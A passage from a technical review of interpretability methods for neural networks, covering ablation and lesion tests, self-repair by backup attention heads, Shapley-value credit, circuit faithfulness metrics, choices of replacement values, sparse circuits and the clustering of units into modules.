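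Malharin and colleagues looked at the variation between lesions. Their network has connections from letters to meanings and among the meaning units, but no hidden units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections at random. After damage to the letter connections, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections among meaning units led only to concrete deficits.

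Damaging the letter connections alone produces a double dissociation if one case of each deficit is enough. But Malharin and colleagues count any difference between the two kinds of word as a disproportionate impairment, so random variation should produce some cases in each direction. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this argument about another network with a single mechanism, describing its apparent dissociations as the tails of a bell curve. Neurologists may see only one patient with a rare deficit, but a researcher can repeat a lesion on many trained copies of an artificial network and compare averages.

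### Backups that hide the loss

Removal can also lead to the opposite error. The network may lose nothing without a module that does important work, because another part takes over at once, without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one layer of a language model was removed, later layers compensated for part of the loss.

They illustrate this with a small model. A component passes on a value x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds a value that depends on both:

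y = x + f(x, u).

Suppose f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. If the input is 3, the first component normally supplies 3 and the second adds 0. If a researcher sets x to 0, the second component supplies 3 instead, so the output does not change. This happens without any change to the weights, because the second component already computes a response to a missing signal.

The output would also stay the same if f were always −x. The second component would then cancel the first, and y would be 0 whether or not the first was present. Removing the first component has no effect in either case, although it supplied the whole output in the earlier case and had no influence on the output in this one.

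In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had previously identified a group of heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads that became active when the first group was ablated.

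Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the activity of a set of heads with its activity on a slightly different text, in which a third name takes the place of the second "John". They score the model by how far it prefers the right name to the wrong one, and define

removal effect = score with the heads' own activity − score with the replaced activity.

The backup heads had a removal effect of 0.74. The primary heads had an effect of only 0.14 because other heads compensated for their loss. A researcher who ranked the heads by these numbers would therefore underestimate the primary heads and conclude that the backups contributed most. The backups did evidently contribute something in the intact model, since replacing them had an effect.

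To prevent this compensation, the researchers hold some later components at the values they had in the intact run:

removal effect with later components held = score with the heads' own activity and the held values − score with the replaced activity and the same held values.

In the small model above, this means keeping the second component's output at 0 while setting x to 0. The model's output then falls from 3 to 0, correctly showing that the first component had supplied all of it. In GPT-2, researchers rarely know in advance which components are backups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of components to hold fixed. With this method, they measured an effect of 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

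Holding later components fixed can also hide a real contribution. In the two-digit network, module 1 affects the answer partly by sending the parity of its digit to module 2. If a researcher silenced module 1 but held module 2 at its original values, module 2 would behave as if the parity signal had arrived. On the pair 0 and 3, the network would still answer 3, and the test would not detect module 1's contribution. The test also no longer measures necessity, because later components could have compensated for the loss if they had not been held fixed.

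### Collateral damage

A large removal effect may also mean that the module does something that many tasks need. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure the loss on the task in question and the damage to other tasks. Their measure of necessity, "kill", is

kill = (intact score − score with the module replaced) / (intact score − score with all candidate components replaced).

Suppose the score is 4 in the intact model, 0 with the module replaced, and −1 with all the heads replaced. Replacing the module lowers the score by 4 and replacing all the heads lowers it by 5, so Kill is 4/5, or 0.8. Kill would be 1 if replacing the module lowered the score as much as replacing all the heads.

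They then replace the same module while the model does other tasks, such as adding two numbers or choosing between "has" and "have", and calculate

net = kill on the chosen task − average kill on the other tasks.

Kill on the chosen task is capped at 1, and negative values on other tasks are set to 0 so that an improvement on one task cannot offset damage to another. If kill is 0.8 on the chosen task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, the average for the others is 0.1 and net is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If removing a module damaged all five tasks equally, its net would be 0.

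A module can score well on kill but badly on net. One fast method estimates each head's importance from gradients, which predict how the score would respond to small changes in activity. On Qwen3-1.7B, a larger language model, the heads it ranked highest matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks. But their net value was negative for three of the five, because many of the same heads ranked near the top for several tasks. These heads resemble the transistors whose removal stopped all three games. Net also depends on the tasks chosen for comparison, so a module can look specific if none of the other tasks needs it.

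The researchers also built a method to find sets of heads that have a large effect together. It gives every head a score, uses the scores to draw sets of heads, and raises the scores of heads in the sets that do the most harm when replaced. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, which worked better than training on single heads throughout. Like training a mask, this method fits the selection to the task, although the final evaluation uses new examples.

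The method averaged 0.65 for kill and 0.48 for net across three models and five tasks, on a scale that favours small sets and has a maximum of 1. Simply replacing each head in turn and ranking the heads by effect gave 0.64 and 0.47. Interactions reversed the ranking of the two groups in GPT-2, but accounting for them made little difference on average.

Holding later heads fixed did not reliably improve the search either. Fixing all eligible later heads lowered kill, net and the performance retained by the selected heads alone on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3 it raised net but lowered the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have no general explanation of when fixing later heads helps.

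### Removing parts in combination

Another way to detect backups is to remove several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this with a very small network that played *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

Removing single units and connections gave seemingly contradictory results. Cutting the connection from unit 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but silencing unit 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, had little effect. Unit 0 represented "no action". One of the network's inputs excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that connection, unit 0 became too active and the player stood still. Cutting the excitatory input as well restored performance, and silencing the whole unit prevented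 the overactivity.

Neuroscientists call such a recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, first observed in cats. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell had earlier reproduced similar effects in models of the brain systems that orient an animal. In the game-playing network, the recovery happened without relearning, since the weights were fixed. A single lesion made the self-connection look essential for playing, but it was needed only while the exciting input was present.

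Fakhar and Hilgetag assign credit with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The researcher starts with every part silenced and restores the parts one at a time. Each part receives credit for the change in performance when it returns. Because this change depends on which parts are already working, the researcher averages over all possible orders:

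credit for a part = average over all orders of (performance just after restoring it − performance just before).

The credits add up to the difference between the intact network's performance and its performance with every part silenced. A part that never affects performance gets 0, and two interchangeable parts get the same credit.

Suppose that both modules in a two-digit network can recognise the first digit and that either is enough. Performance on this sub-task is 1 if at least one module is working and 0, meaning chance, if neither is. Removing module 1 alone costs nothing, and neither does removing module 2 alone, but removing both costs everything. There are only two orders in which to restore them:

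| Order | Credit for module 1 | Credit for module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1, then module 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Module 2, then module 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one module at a time would give each a score of 0, although together they perform the whole task. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. To measure specialisation, a researcher would repeat the calculation for the second digit and check whether each module's credit differs between the two digits.

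However, the modules would also get half the credit each if the sub-task needed both of them. Restoring the first would then add nothing and restoring the second would add 1, whatever the order. Fakhar and Hilgetag distinguish such cases with a further measure:

interaction = credit for the pair treated as one part − credit for module 1 with module 2 silenced − credit for module 2 with module 1 silenced.

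With two redundant modules, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

The Shapley value also differs from the result of holding later components fixed. In the small model of self-repair, either component can supply the full output of 3 when the other is missing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Holding the backup at its normal value of 0 instead credits the first component with the full 3, which is what it contributed in the intact run. The Shapley value also counts what the backup could contribute if the first component were missing.

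The same distinction affects Fakhar and Hilgetag's main result. Unit 0 had the highest Shapley value, and they conclude that single lesions had missed its importance. But the intact network played about as well without unit 0, so its high value must come from networks in which other parts were also missing. Whether this makes unit 0 important to the intact network depends on which kind of importance the researcher means.

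An exact calculation requires testing every combination of working and silenced parts. There are four combinations for two modules, but more than 500,000 for 19 units and about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2's 144 heads. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders of the parts. Most combinations also silence much of the network, so the remaining parts receive signals even less like those in training than they would after a single lesion. In a recurrent network, a unit's contribution may also change from one time step to the next. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to track such changes.

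## Running the module without the rest of the network

The opposite of removing a module is to keep it and ablate everything else, leaving the weights at their trained values. This is the most literal test of whether a module can do a sub-task alone. But the module was trained with inputs from the parts that are now switched off, so the researcher has to replace those inputs with something.

### Faithfulness and completeness

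Researchers who study language models often call a module a circuit, especially when they specify the connections between its components as well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, evaluate circuits with two measures:

faithfulness = (score with only the module active − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full network − score with everything ablated)

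completeness = (score with the module ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full network − score with everything ablated).

A perfect module has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the full network scores 4, the module alone 3.2, the network without the module 0.8, and the network with everything ablated 0. Faithfulness is then 0.8 and completeness 0.2. One minus completeness equals what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call kill, as long as both count the same components.

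The two measures can disagree. If each module in the two-digit network can recognise the first digit on its own, each scores 1 for faithfulness on that sub-task but also 1 for completeness, because the other module can do it alone. If the sub-task needs both modules, each scores 0 on both measures.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect on both measures when the task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A module of 11 neurons kept 95 per cent of that probability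 when all other neurons were set to zero. When only those 11 were set to zero, 20 per cent remained. The attention heads kept running in both tests.

### What can stand in for the missing inputs

Replacing an activation can lower the score in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried. Spoofing means that the replacement carries false information, so later components treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A test of whether module 1 can work without module 2 is meant to measure deletion, but the score reflects both.

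For the earlier example of a connection that signals the second digit's parity with a value near +1 (odd) or −1 (even), the usual replacements would work as follows:

| Replacement | What module 1 receives | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero works as "no signal" |
| Average over many inputs | About 0, if odd and even are equally common | The average does not disturb the module |
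| Value from a random input | +1 or −1, with the wrong parity half the time | A realistic but wrong signal does no more harm than a missing one |
| Value from a matched input | The parity of a digit that the researcher picks | The two inputs differ only in the information to be removed |
| Learned constant | The fixed value that does least harm | Fitting the constant does not improve the module |

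Researchers who study language models often use matched inputs. They might change the names in a sentence and keep all the other words, which avoids most contradictory signals. But they have to design suitable pairs for every task, and the replacement can still contain useful information about the original sentence.

Li and Janson propose using the learned constant as the replacement. They start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent until the network's output is as close as possible to the intact network's. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. Suppose that constants of −1, 0 and 1 give errors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Choosing −1 or 1 at random gives an average error of 0.8, and no random choice among constants can have a lower average error than the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from another input-independent replacement must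 come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with the name task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used. For the median component, the learned constant caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero, 33.0 per cent as much as the average and 17.7 per cent as much as the value from a random input. The choice of replacement value also affected how well modules worked alone. Among modules with 1,000 connections, the best had 32 per cent less error with learned constants than with matched inputs, 62 per cent less than with averages and 88 per cent less than with values from random inputs.

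The drawback is that the test now involves training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps. A constant gives module 1 no information about which digit is in the input, but it could push the module's units into a range where they separate the digits better than they did in the full network. Fitting constants to an untrained network in the same way would show how much they can contribute.

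### How much the score depends on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for the same name task. Those researchers had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages and reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. Using values from other inputs instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

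The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full network scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the module scores 2 on both. Averaging the scores first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50 + 200) / 2, or 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues found a few individual sentences with percentages in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full network scores close to zero because it barely favours the right name.

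They argue that the values used to replace the rest of the network's activations partly define the task. Averages and values from other inputs remove only the information that varies between inputs. If every test sentence should end in a name, the replaced activations still carry the information that a name comes next, and the module only has to pick the right one. Zeros remove that information as well, so the module must also determine that a name is needed.

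Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The module needs this connection if its value is replaced with zero, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, because that value contains the same position. Three automatic methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but they used values from other inputs, while the correct circuit had been defined using zeros. Once both used the same replacement, and all three methods worked with individual connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

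### Scoring higher than the full network

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if some of the ablated components lower the task score. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 1, so the full network scores 2. The first component alone scores 3, for a faithfulness of 1.5. It does better at the task than the full network but does not reproduce its behaviour.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a large effect of this kind. They gave language models a list of sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label, so the models had to infer what the labels meant from the examples. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads record the class of each sentence at its label. Other heads, the "readers", attend to labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy them. A third group, the "brakes", suppresses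 whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao kept the heads that they had identified and replaced the output of all the others with their output on another prompt that used the same labels. They did this only at the position where the model answers. The full network kept running at all earlier positions, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. The score is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. Adding the changes they report to the intact model's margins gives:

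| Heads kept | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin for both kinds of label. Dividing by the intact margin gives 49 and 59 per cent, while the faithfulness formula, which subtracts the score with no heads, gives 59 and 51 per cent. With the 189 heads, faithfulness is about 230 per cent for both kinds of label, probably because the remaining heads in the later layers mostly lower the margin. Removing them raised it.

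In the full network, the brakes correct a bias towards the most recent label. Removing 24 of them raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but brought the bias back. A module can therefore score higher on average by leaving out part of how the network normally does the task.

The results also depended heavily on the replacement. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the identified heads did about as badly as a random set or no heads at all, so the test could not distinguish between them. Averages over prompts in the same format worked, but only if they did not mix different pairs of labels. In an early version of the experiment, Gao and Gao mistakenly mixed them, which could change the results by up to 1 on the same scale.

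Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found that the usual formula is especially unreliable for single questions. In one case, a model scored 0.17 on a multiple-choice question and 0.39 on an altered version meant to serve as the baseline. A module scored 0.09, worse than either, but its faithfulness was 1.32 because the numerator and the denominator were both negative. They propose a measure that penalises scores above and below the full network's equally:

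bounded faithfulness = 1 − min( |full score − module score| / |full score − baseline score|, 1 ).

If the full network scores 2 and the baseline is 0, modules that score 1 and 3 both get 0.5, because each is 1 away from the full network's score. This is a better measure of how closely a module matches the full network's score, although two modules can reach the same score in different ways.

### Small modules in weight-sparse transformers

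In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make modules easier to find by changing how the network is trained. At every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of units that kept the error at 0.15 when every other unit was held at its average over the training data. That error corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 per cent. On average, the modules were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the module's units severely harmed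 performance, so the modules also passed the removal test.

The module for closing strings had just 12 units and 9 connections. Another module detected whether a list was nested inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Because a long list would dilute this average, the researchers predicted that it would make the full model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. This confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because it tests what the module contributes in the intact network.

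Gao and colleagues preferred averages partly because a test that swaps activations between matched inputs can miss part of a module. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between the prompts leaves the name unchanged, so the test would miss the units that copy it.

The researchers acknowledge that their modules do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, which was true for only some tasks. It also requires the module to keep working when each unit outside it takes any value that occurs in the training data, and early results suggested that this was much harder than setting those units to their averages. Besides fitting the mask that selects the units, the researchers adjust the scale and offset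 of the model's final outputs, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the approach on three English tasks. Weight-sparse models again tended to have smaller modules, although the advantage was less consistent for one task. Drori then made up a nonsense version of a task in which the model normally continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The right answers became "is" for men and "when" for women. Using a mask, Drori found about 30 units that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed only about 10, so a module's size gives some indication of whether the ability is real, but its accuracy alone does not.

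Some units also changed their role when the rest of the network was switched off. One unit distinguished questions from statements when its module ran alone, but not in the full model. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The masks were trained only on sentences with a man and a woman, so a module could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 masks trained from different random starts, 77 reached the required accuracy. Many of these failed almost completely on sentences where both names had the same gender, which the full model got right 81 per cent of the time.

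Drori identified one possible cause. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before the final readout. If many units each add a little to the right answer, a module with only a few of them would normally have a weak effect, but the rescaling amplifies it. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger modules. These generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so the change did not solve the problem.

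These results show that the pruning method can find misleading modules, but not that the 20 Python modules are misleading. Drori used different tasks, and replaced activations with zeros because that gave smaller modules, but later suggested that replacing them with averages might have been more faithful. A commenter on Drori's post suggested ablating random subsets of the units outside the module. If training always ablates the same units, it can pick ones whose effects happen to cancel out, which is harder if the subset keeps changing.

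Weights may also need to be sparse during training to make modules smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned an image classifier after training. Its weights became more modular, but at the same level of faithfulness its modules were slightly larger, with their share of all units rising by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points in the main comparison. In another comparison, two pruned models had larger modules than the original when activations outside the module were replaced with averages. When the replacement values came from other images, the modules were still larger in the model with 70 per cent of its weights removed, but the difference was no longer clear in the model with 90 per cent removed.

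### Modules that work in new combinations

Shi and colleagues also encouraged sparsity by penalising the size of the weights when they trained their network on five calculations. In 30 training runs from different random starts, they consistently found modules selective for one calculation. They found similar patterns in networks trained on logical rules or pairs of handwritten digits, and in a small transformer, although performance on the other tasks fell by varying amounts.

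The modules overlapped most in the early layers, where many weights mattered for several calculations. In the later layers, more of the weights mattered for only one. Shi and colleagues measured this with a score that rises as each weight's importance becomes concentrated on a single calculation. Without the penalty, the median score at the end of training was between 0.28 and 0.38 in all three hidden layers. With a strong penalty, it rose during training from 0.52 to 0.88 in the deepest layer but stayed comparatively low in the first. The early layers may overlap more because all five calculations start from the same inputs, so they can share the first steps of processing them.

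Without the penalty, the modules kept about a quarter of the weights, mostly because of the selection rule, and only partly carried out their own calculations. A weak penalty made them more accurate at about the same size, and a stronger one made them much smaller with little loss of accuracy.

Shi and colleagues then connected the modules in new ways, without retraining, to calculate a(a + b). In the first arrangement, the addition module calculated a + b and the multiplication module multiplied the result by a. In the second, one module calculated a² and another ab, and the addition module added the results. For a = 3 and b = 2, the first calculates 3 × 5 and the second 9 + 6, so both should give 15. With the two strongest penalties, both arrangements did at least as well as the full network, which had learned a(a + b) directly. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the modules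 were much larger.

This is stronger evidence that a module can work alone than a score on its usual inputs, because another module has to be able to use its output. But the researchers made the test easier by rounding each output to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which removes small errors. They also chose which module received each result. The experiment therefore shows that the modules have the necessary capacities, but the full network may not use them in this way when it calculates a(a + b) itself.

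### From one version of a task to another

A module that works on the inputs used to find it may fail on other versions of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using three language models and four tasks, including the name task and adding numbers. They made several versions of each task, with different wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each version, keeping 5 per cent of the model's connections. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another version than that version's own circuit did, and the gap was larger than random variation in the test examples could explain.

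Of 136 comparisons between two versions of a task, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. These totals mostly reflect a single task, which accounts for 101 of the comparisons. Each prompt in that task lists which object is in which box, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons.

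A failed transfer suggests that the model handles the two versions differently, though it could also mean that the 5 per cent limit left out connections that matter more for one version. If transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Overlap between circuits was only a rough guide to whether transfer worked, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one, and 0.54 for those that worked in both.

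The in-context learning circuit had a similar limit. Gao and Gao first identified its heads using arbitrary labels. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", those heads kept only a quarter to a half of the margin that came from the examples rather than the words' meanings. Covering this case in Qwen3-4B took another 110 heads, increasing the set from 79 to 189. With arbitrary labels, the extra heads attended to the same places but had little effect on the answer.

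High faithfulness does not show that a module has a single function either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit that handled both. The circuit they found in Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The search had evidently combined two largely different modules, which could not be seen from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

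Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter most for each one before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by checking whether a circuit found on one group is less faithful on the others.

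## Activity patterns and where to draw a module's boundary

A researcher can also study a module without training anything, by comparing its activity on different inputs. The network runs as usual, so there are no missing inputs to replace, and there is no readout or mask that could learn the sub-task itself.

### Comparing hidden states

The third metric in Béna and Goodman's 2025 paper, after module probing and ablation, works this way. If module 1 serves the first digit, its hidden state should stay similar when the first digit stays the same and the second changes. Two hidden states have a correlation of 1 if their units follow the same pattern of high and low values, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. For each digit, the metric is

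correlation score = (r_same − r_all) / (1 − r_all),

where r_same is the average correlation between states from examples that share that digit, and r_all is the average over all pairs of examples. Subtracting r_all matters because some units may be high on almost every input, which makes any two states correlate. Suppose r_all is 0.2, and r_same is 0.7 for the first digit and 0.25 for the second. The scores are then about 0.63 and 0.06. As in module probing, the module's specialisation is the difference between them, here about 0.56.

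Béna and Goodman link this metric to domain specificity because it measures what a module responds to, not how much information its activity carries about the digit. Suppose module 1 has one pattern of activity for every odd first digit and the opposite pattern for every even one. With equally common, independent digits, r_same is 1 for the first digit and r_all is 0, so the module counts as fully specialised, although only the digit's parity can be decoded from its activity. But a module that separates all ten digits perfectly scores below 1 if its state also reflects the slant of the pen strokes.

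The metric also needs an untrained baseline. Two images of a 0 usually look more alike than a 0 and a 7, so even a random module that receives only the first image should get a positive score. A correlation also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the module's activity. In a comparison that Béna and Goodman borrow from the neuroscientists Adolphs and Anderson, watching a car's speedometer would reveal how fast the car is going but little about what makes it move.

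### Finding groups of units

Researchers who test a module for specialisation assume that they have drawn its boundary in the right place, but most networks have no built-in division to guide them. Béna and Goodman built two modules into their network's wiring and measured only those. They acknowledge that this could miss specialised structures spread across both.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for groups of units in ordinary image classifiers. They treated each unit as a point in a graph, where the strength of the link between two units was either the size of the weight between them or the squared correlation between their activities. They then used spectral clustering to divide the graph so that strongly linked units mostly ended up together, split each cluster by layer, and tested the resulting groups.

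One study called a group of units important if accuracy dropped when the group was removed, and coherent if its units responded to related features or served the same classes. It tested for related features by generating an image that excited the group as strongly as possible and recording the total activity, since a single image is unlikely to excite units that respond to very different things. It tested for shared classes by checking whether removing the group harmed some classes much more than others. Each group was compared with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

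They summarised the comparisons in two ways. A rank statistic is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones, and rises if unusually many rank near the top. An effect measure is 1 if the average group scores the same as its random counterparts. These are some of the results for clusters found across the whole network:

| Network | Links based on | Importance (rank) | Importance (effect) | Joint excitation (effect) |
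|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, small photographs | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| | Activity | 1.40 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| | Activity | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.07 |

In the smaller network, unusually many of the groups found by clustering were highly important, but the average group was less important than a random one. Clustering therefore found some important groups but did not divide the whole network into important parts. In VGG-16, the groups were more important than random ones by both measures.

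Groups rarely specialised in particular classes, and removing one usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. Groups did tend to respond to related features, but this is partly circular when the links between units come from activity, because one image can easily excite units that tend to be active together. This circularity may explain why activity-based groups did so much better in the smaller network, but it cannot explain why weight-based groups did almost as well as activity-based ones in VGG-16.

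Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study. It does not identify a group's sub-task, and a group could be important and coherent without having a sub-task a person would recognise.

### What units receive and what they affect

The choice of links also matters. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two ways of deciding whether units belong together. Upstream measures depend on what drives the units, and downstream measures depend on what the units affect. For two units with activations h₁ and h₂, one measure of each kind is

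upstream similarity = | average over inputs of (h₁ − mean h₁)(h₂ − mean h₂) |

downstream similarity = | average over inputs of Σ (effect of h₁ on output k) × (effect of h₂ on output k) |.

An effect here is how much an output changes for a tiny change in the unit's activation, and the sum runs over all outputs. In the two-digit network, two units in module 1 might both respond to closed loops, but one feeds module 1's readout and the other connects only to module 2. An upstream measure would group them, but a downstream measure might not.

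Lange and colleagues trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They used four basic measures, two upstream and two downstream, and a rescaled version of each. For every measure, they searched for the groups of units that gave the highest Q, using similarities between units in place of connections. They had expected all the measures to agree. Measures of the same kind usually agreed well, but upstream and downstream groups agreed little.

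Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was present before training, so it is weak evidence of what the networks had learned. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream measures. Recognising single digits may not divide naturally into sub-tasks, so the upstream and downstream groups might match better on a task that does, though the researchers expect the mismatch to be robust.

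A high Q can also be misleading. In one study, dropout raised Q more than the other training methods tested, although the researchers had predicted a decrease. Their explanation is that switching off random units encourages units to become near-copies of one another, and copies are easy to cluster. Such a cluster may also look important in a removal test, because removing every copy destroys information that would survive the removal of a random group. Neither a high Q nor a large effect from removal shows that the network has divided its work into sub-tasks.

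### Modules that are not sets of units

Clustering still assumes that each unit belongs to one module. Saha and colleagues drop this assumption. They multiply the hidden state h by a matrix Q (unrelated to the modularity score), so that

z = Qh,

and divide z into a block for computation A, a block for computation B, and a residual block for everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what the matrix may do:

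- Unit: it only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- Orthogonal: it rotates the space of activations, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to those of the other blocks.
- Linear: it may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit, as long as another matrix can reverse the change.

Each level includes the previous one. Suppose two units carry two quantities, a and b, and their activations are a + b and a − b. Removing either unit damages both quantities, but a 45-degree rotation gives one coordinate that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. If the activations are a and a + b instead, no rotation can separate the quantities, because changing a moves the state along (1, 1), changing b moves it along (0, 1), and these directions are not at right angles. A general linear map can still separate them by subtracting the first activation from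 the second.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues learn the matrix together with two linear readouts, so that each block contains enough information for its own task. They then discard the readouts and run the original network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block of z to zero, convert the result back into a hidden state, and let the network continue. The answer comes from the network's own outputs, so the new readouts cannot supply it. The score is the double-dissociation index:

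DDI = max( min(own loss A, own loss B) − max(side loss A, side loss B), 0 ).

A task's own loss is the accuracy it loses without its own block, and its side loss is the accuracy it loses without the other block. The index is the smaller own loss minus the larger side loss, so one strong effect cannot make up for a weak one. For example, if the own losses are 0.6 and 0.5 and the side losses are 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

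Researchers trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and tried to separate two tasks that have little in common. One task requires the network to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used tanh units, and others used softplus units, whose output is close to zero for very negative inputs and grows without limit as the input increases.

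| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the first row, they assigned units to tasks by comparing how much each unit's activity varied in the two tasks. By this measure, 74 per cent of the softplus units strongly favoured one task, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh units. Removing the tanh units that favoured one task impaired performance on the other task too much. Searching for a better set of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A researcher who tested only sets of units would have concluded that the tanh networks did not separate the two tasks.

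In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Sets of units and rotated subspaces both gave scores near zero, and only the general linear map worked:

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion (%) | Accuracy on colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 |
| Motion | 51 | 84 |
| Colour | 85 | 56 |
| Residual | 72 | 72 |

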